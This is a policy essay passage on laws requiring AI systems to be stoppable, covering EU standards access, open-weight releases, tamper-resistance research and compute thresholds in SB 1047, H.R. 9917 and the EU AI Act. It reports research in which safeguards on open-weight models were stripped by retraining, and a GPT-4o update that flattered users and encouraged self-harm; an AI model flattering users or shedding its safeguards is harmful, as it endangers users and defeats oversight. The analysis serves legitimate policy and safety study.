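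In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether people should have to pay for standards that have legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, had asked the European Commission for four standards used in product-safety law, mainly for toys. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed.

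On March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. The four were "harmonised" standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Court held that these effects make such standards part of EU law, and that people need to be able to read them to know what the law requires. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

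The judgment concerned access to documents that the Commission holds, which is narrower than some accounts suggest. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order every standards body to publish for free. ISO and the IEC later went to the EU's General Court to challenge the release of standards based on their texts. The ruling should help people read the human-oversight standard for AI once the Commission has formally recognised it, but it gives them no right to TS 8200 or to a draft.

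American courts have reached a similar result on different legal grounds. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that governments had made part of the law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

### Should a law make a standard binding?

A law can require companies to follow a standard, or it can treat following the standard as one way to comply, as the AI Act does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as a way for providers to show that they comply, and a provider may use another method if it can show that the result is good enough. The Stop Rogue AI Act would use government purchasing, so its standards would bind federal agencies and their contractors.

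The main argument for referring to a standard in law is precision. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't define "shut down", and a standard could specify which programs must end, in what order and how to test them. EU machinery law already works like this. It requires an emergency stop to halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and ISO 13850 supplies the details. Engineers can revise such details more easily than legislators can, and a developer that sells in many countries would rather build to one specification than to a different one for each country.

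Voluntary documents can also acquire legal force without a vote. According to National Law Review, the ten American practices will probably become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions will probably appear in contracts and insurance forms. If courts will use a standard anyway, legislators have reason to decide openly which one and for what purpose.

Critics object that a law that refers to a standard hands part of lawmaking to private committees, where large companies can afford to send more experts than charities can. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about how transparent CEN and CENELEC are and who sits on their AI committee. Charging for standards makes this worse, since people could have to follow a text that they had no part in writing and must pay to read.

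A legal reference to a standard can also become outdated. US federal agencies can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard into their rules, and must amend those rules to adopt a newer one. TS 8200 was published more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face. A law that automatically adopted each new edition would stay current, but would let the standards committee change companies' legal duties without the legislature's approval.

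The stronger objection at present is that the AI standards contain too little to enforce. A company could follow a framework for controllability, keep excellent records and still need an hour to stop its agents. Legislators could avoid this by writing the required results into the law itself, including a maximum stopping time for each kind of system and a minimum success rate in drills. They could then refer to a standard for the test method, provided everyone can read that standard for free.

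## Does releasing a model's weights help safety or defeat a stop order?

A standard for stopping AI systems needs someone who can carry out the stop. For a hosted model, that is usually the developer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them controls a separate copy. Each holder can still switch off their own, but nobody can switch off every copy.

If the furniture retailer ran its purchasing agent on a downloaded model, it could still revoke the agent's credentials or turn off the machine. The only control lost would be the developer's ability to cut the agent off if the retailer failed to act. People who worry about careless or malicious users see that loss as the main objection to open weights, while people who worry about governments and large companies see it as the main attraction.

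### Why nobody can recall published weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

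A stop order could therefore reach some of the places where an open-weight model runs, but not others.

| Who has the model | What an order could do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | End its own hosted service | Every downloaded copy |
| A website that distributes weights | Remove the files | Copies people already have, and sharing between them |
| A cloud company that sells the model's answers | Cut off its customers | The same customers, if they move to another host |
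| A business with its own servers | Stop that copy, if officials know about it | Everyone else's copies |
| A private person, or a host abroad | Very little | Probably everything |

Even if nearly everyone obeyed an order to delete a released model, some copies would remain. If 10,000 people had copies and 99.9% of them deleted theirs, about ten copies would be left, and anyone who had one could make more.

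An order to hosts could still greatly reduce use of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. Most people who want to use such a model have to go through a host, and anyone who wants to run a thousand agents at once needs a data centre. The order would achieve much less for smaller models, because they can run on a laptop.

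### The case for open release

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Open Source AI* (2008) that open designs would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. He wrote before the current generation of models, whose behaviour depends mostly on their weights. Outsiders can learn little from the source code about what such a model has learned, so they need access to the weights to search it for errors.

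Casper and colleagues report that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the frontier. A researcher with the weights can examine what happens inside the model, repeat an experiment years later and publish results the developer dislikes. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can change the system halfway through a study or close the researcher's account.

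Open weights also remove the single point of control. A hospital running a downloaded model would have had no interruption during the 18-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models that began in June 2026. Security teams want open models for a similar reason. They can analyse an attack on their own machines without sending confidential logs to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model halfway through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, accepts that openness may reduce the chance that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI.

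### The case against it

Bostrom was more worried about competition. If developers share what they know, the leader's advantage shrinks, and a safety measure that causes delay is more likely to lose it the lead. Anthropic's current policy of pausing only if it has a significant lead fits his argument. Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. That would not require anyone to publish weights.

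Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) also argued, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, that for some very capable future models the risks of publishing weights may outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers can obtain many of the benefits in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers deeper access. Such access answers the argument from outside study fairly well, as long as someone other than the developer selects the researchers. It doesn't answer the argument about control, because the company can end the access.

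Seger and colleagues also questioned the comparison with open-source software, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair that most users install. A model's developer may not know how to repair it, and a user who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old version. The user can also leave out the developer's filters, which are separate programs. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

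### How much risk does a release add?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics often failed to ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists, after allowing for existing defences. Showing that an open model can help a criminal is not enough, since a search engine or a closed model may help just as much. They found that for most kinds of misuse, the research at the time was too weak to estimate marginal risk.

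This is the right comparison for a single release, but several releases can each pass the test and still add up to a large risk. If each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the last one, ten releases raise it by 63%. A regulator would therefore also have to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

Weak evidence of risk is also a poor reason to release a model's weights, because a developer that delays can still publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. The evidence has improved only slowly since 2024. To estimate marginal risk, a developer has to test what its model could do after a malicious user retrained it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. OpenAI concluded that even a maliciously retrained version was less capable than its closed model o3 and did not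 substantially advance what open models could do. This was the kind of marginal-risk argument Kapoor and colleagues wanted, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

### Can weights destroy themselves?

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by publishing weights that become useless when somebody retrains them for harm. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the idea. They wanted a model that was no better a starting point for a harmful task than a blank one. For a given number of training examples, they measured

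advantage = best score from the published model − best score from a blank model

and aimed to bring this to zero or below. An attacker would then gain nothing from the developer's expensive training.

Their method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model for the harmful task. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that this retraining works poorly, while keeping the model good at its intended task. After many repetitions, the model should be hard to retrain for the harmful task.

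Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but resist learning to identify their gender. They removed the gendered pronouns because with them even a blank model could learn the blocked task from ten examples. Their simulated attacker took only 16 training steps, but the protection held against real retraining of up to 1,000 steps. The retrained model did about as well as a blank one on the blocked task, and it could still identify professions. A simpler method without the inner loop gave no protection.

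The experiment tested one task, a harmless stand-in for a harmful one. The developer also has to know in advance which task to block and has to collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence in the mechanism.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAM, which makes harmful retraining damage the whole model. Training changes the weights in small steps, and for each kind of data there is a direction that reduces the model's errors fastest. SEAM adjusts the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers. If g<sub>a</sub> and g<sub>b</sub> are the gradients (the directions in which the errors on harmful and ordinary data increase fastest), a small harmful training step of size η changes the ordinary error by about

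−η × (g<sub>a</sub> · g<sub>b</sub>)

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the attacker's progress on harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also makes the harmful answers harder to learn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They report that the models remained useful for legitimate work, that light retraining left them largely harmless, and that heavy retraining made them collapse. But the examples in the simulated attacks came from the same collection as those used to build the defence. The formula also describes only a small step from the published weights, so it doesn't guarantee what happens after many steps.

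O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning potentially dangerous biology by removing documents about it from the training data. The models had 6.9 billion weights, and the stronger of the two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the missing subject. That was more than ten times as long as defences added after training lasted, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question.

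These figures offer limited reassurance, because 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. Casper and colleagues also note that even thousands of training steps may cost an attacker little. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective.

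Defences against retraining have held up less well in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Every model could be made to comply with harmful requests while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. The paper does not list SEAM among the defences tested, so SEAM's results still need an independent check.

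There may also be a theoretical limit to how well models can be made to resist retraining. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no existing method comes with a mathematical guarantee. They designed one that provably slows retraining by people who aren't trying to defeat it, but they also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of such methods, including their own, with modest resources. This kind of defence could still prevent accidents, such as a company unintentionally weakening a model's safeguards while adapting it for customer service.

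Mathematically verified limits on what a model can do might eventually give stronger protection, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models.

Even a perfect version of these methods would not replace a stop order. They act only when somebody retrains the weights, so they would not stop an agent that runs on the original weights and breaks into a company's computers. No official could trigger them, and they would not affect copies already running normally.

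### How far behind are open models?

The effect of a stop order for hosted models depends partly on how soon people can download an equivalent model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of the lag was three months.

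The gap seems to be larger for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. On that estimate, a gap that looks like four months could be nearly eight. The post also mentions that testers often reach open models through outside hosts that may run them badly, which could make the models look worse than they are.

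One reading of the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test would allow a year's delay before a new model needed a stop mechanism. All these estimates are shorter than a year, so by then people could probably download an equally capable model.

A rule that covers only hosted models therefore gives temporary protection against misuse. If officials withdrew a hosted model in January because it helped criminals find software flaws, the same ability would probably become available for download between May and August. The withdrawal would give software companies until then to repair the flaws.

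As with models run abroad, it matters much less that an equivalent open model exists when the aim is to stop a particular system that is out of control. New abilities also tend to appear first in closed models, so requiring stop mechanisms for hosted models covers the systems whose behaviour people have had the least time to study.

### How the law treats open weights

Amendments to California's SB 1047 answered the objection that open-source developers couldn't shut down other people's copies of a model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), exempted derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, and unmodified copies still counted as derivatives.

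The rest of the bill would still have applied to open models after the amendment. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to assess whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause or enable a catastrophe. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Anyone who retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own. Open-source developers could still have objected to liability for misuse, but the bill no longer required a shutdown they could not carry out.

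The federal bill, H.R. 9917, avoids the problem because its hosted-service test probably doesn't cover downloaded models. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC, in an interview his office reposted, that once developers release weights, people "can change whatever it is they want". His side did not rule out adding open-weight models to an "alert system" later.

Lieu's statement that the bill would not affect open-weight models is slightly too broad. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives applies to any company that operates the technology and offers it to others, even if another company developed it. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting a sufficiently expensive open-weight model would have to be able to stop it. The model's developer would have no duty under the bill if it earned its money by licensing the weights to businesses that run them on their own servers.

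The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the bill's definitions, but the bill does not specify which way this should count. A Secretary could exempt hosts of open models because they think customers can easily go elsewhere, or could try to include developers that publish weights. Those developers would then need to be able to stop inference on machines they don't control, which would in effect forbid them to publish. A court might doubt that Congress meant to let the Secretary impose a ban by changing a definition, so Congress would do better to settle the question itself.

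The European Union's AI Act has a narrow exemption for open-source general-purpose models. It excuses providers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they must not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A high-risk system built on an open model must still have a stop button.

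Models that pose "systemic risk" lose the exemption. Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand a withdrawal or recall, but neither would bring back an open model any more effectively than an American order would. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities.

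That power may be necessary, because leading open models can fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150, although GPT-5 took an estimated 11 times as much computing. The dollar figure in the table is a rough estimate that assumes chips do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour.

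| Law or bill | Threshold | Kimi K2.5 as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 58% |
| SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | About 12% ($12 million) |

The last figure covers only the training run. Experiments and failed runs would add to the development cost, but the total would reach the threshold only if they cost more than seven times as much as the run itself. So even a large American cloud company that hosted Kimi K2.5 might have no duty under H.R. 9917 to be able to stop it. Legislators who want to cover such models would need a threshold based on what a model can do.

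### Exempt open weights, set conditions or regulate hosts?

| Option | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt open-weight models | Impossible duties for developers | Hosted copies that somebody could easily stop |
| Set conditions before release | The release of a model that fails its tests | Models released abroad, and dangers the tests don't reveal |
| Regulate hosts | Large-scale use through known companies | Copies on private or foreign machines |

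An exemption makes sense for copies the developer doesn't control, because nobody should have a legal duty they can't perform. It makes much less sense to exempt every copy of a model just because its weights are public, since a cloud company can stop an open model on its own servers as easily as a closed one. The final version of SB 1047 got this roughly right by basing the duty on what the developer controlled, and Congress could apply the same test to hosts.

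Conditions on releasing a model's weights apply at the last moment when a stop is still possible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks developers to build safeguards into the model but calls the available methods early-stage. A law that required tamper-proof weights today would therefore amount to a ban on releasing them. A more realistic law could require developers to test what their model can do after hostile retraining, and to release it in stages. A developer might offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights only if it found nothing serious.

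Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what else people can download. Suppose waiting four months costs the public $80 million in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. If holding back the weights would prevent the whole disaster, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of discovering such a danger during the trial is above 0.8%. If a similar open model is already available, so that holding back this one would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the chance must be above 8%. The test for release should therefore consider how much risk a model adds to what is already available, and the strictest conditions should apply to a model clearly more capable than any other open one.

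Developers could also keep some control permanently. In a split deployment, users download most of the model but the developer keeps the rest on its own server, so the developer can still stop it. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing part and that the constant communication slows the model. Another method ties a model to approved hardware, which they expect to be useful only in niche cases. Neither is really an open release, since users can't run the full model independently.

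The hardest problem for any national condition on releasing weights is that many of the best open models come from China. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, compared with 141 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. American or European conditions would not bind Moonshot. If they discouraged only domestic developers, users would have fewer alternatives to Chinese models and be little safer.

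Regulating hosts avoids part of this problem, because a government can give orders to a cloud company in its own country wherever the model came from. The law could require hosts to keep a working stop mechanism, verify large customers and remove a model when they receive a valid order. Hosts would also need to recognise the model, even if someone had modified the weights slightly, renamed it and uploaded it again. Casper and colleagues describe methods that check whether one set of weights derives from another, and hidden marks that identify a model. Researchers still struggle to make these marks hard to remove without making them obvious. Distribution sites already find it difficult to identify models that break the sites' rules.

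Some cloud companies rent out bare machines and don't know what their customers run. Requiring these companies to inspect every job would expose confidential work. A law could instead require them to identify customers who rent enough computing power to run thousands of agents, and to be able to cut off those customers' machines.

None of this affects a model on a private computer. Governments would have to protect the likely targets of those copies, and they have some time to do it because open models lag behind closed ones. If a hosted model can find flaws in hospital software six months before an open one can, the hospital's suppliers have six months to find the flaws with it and install repairs. They would lose some of that time if officials withdrew the hosted model from everyone, which is another reason to exempt trusted defenders from a stop order.
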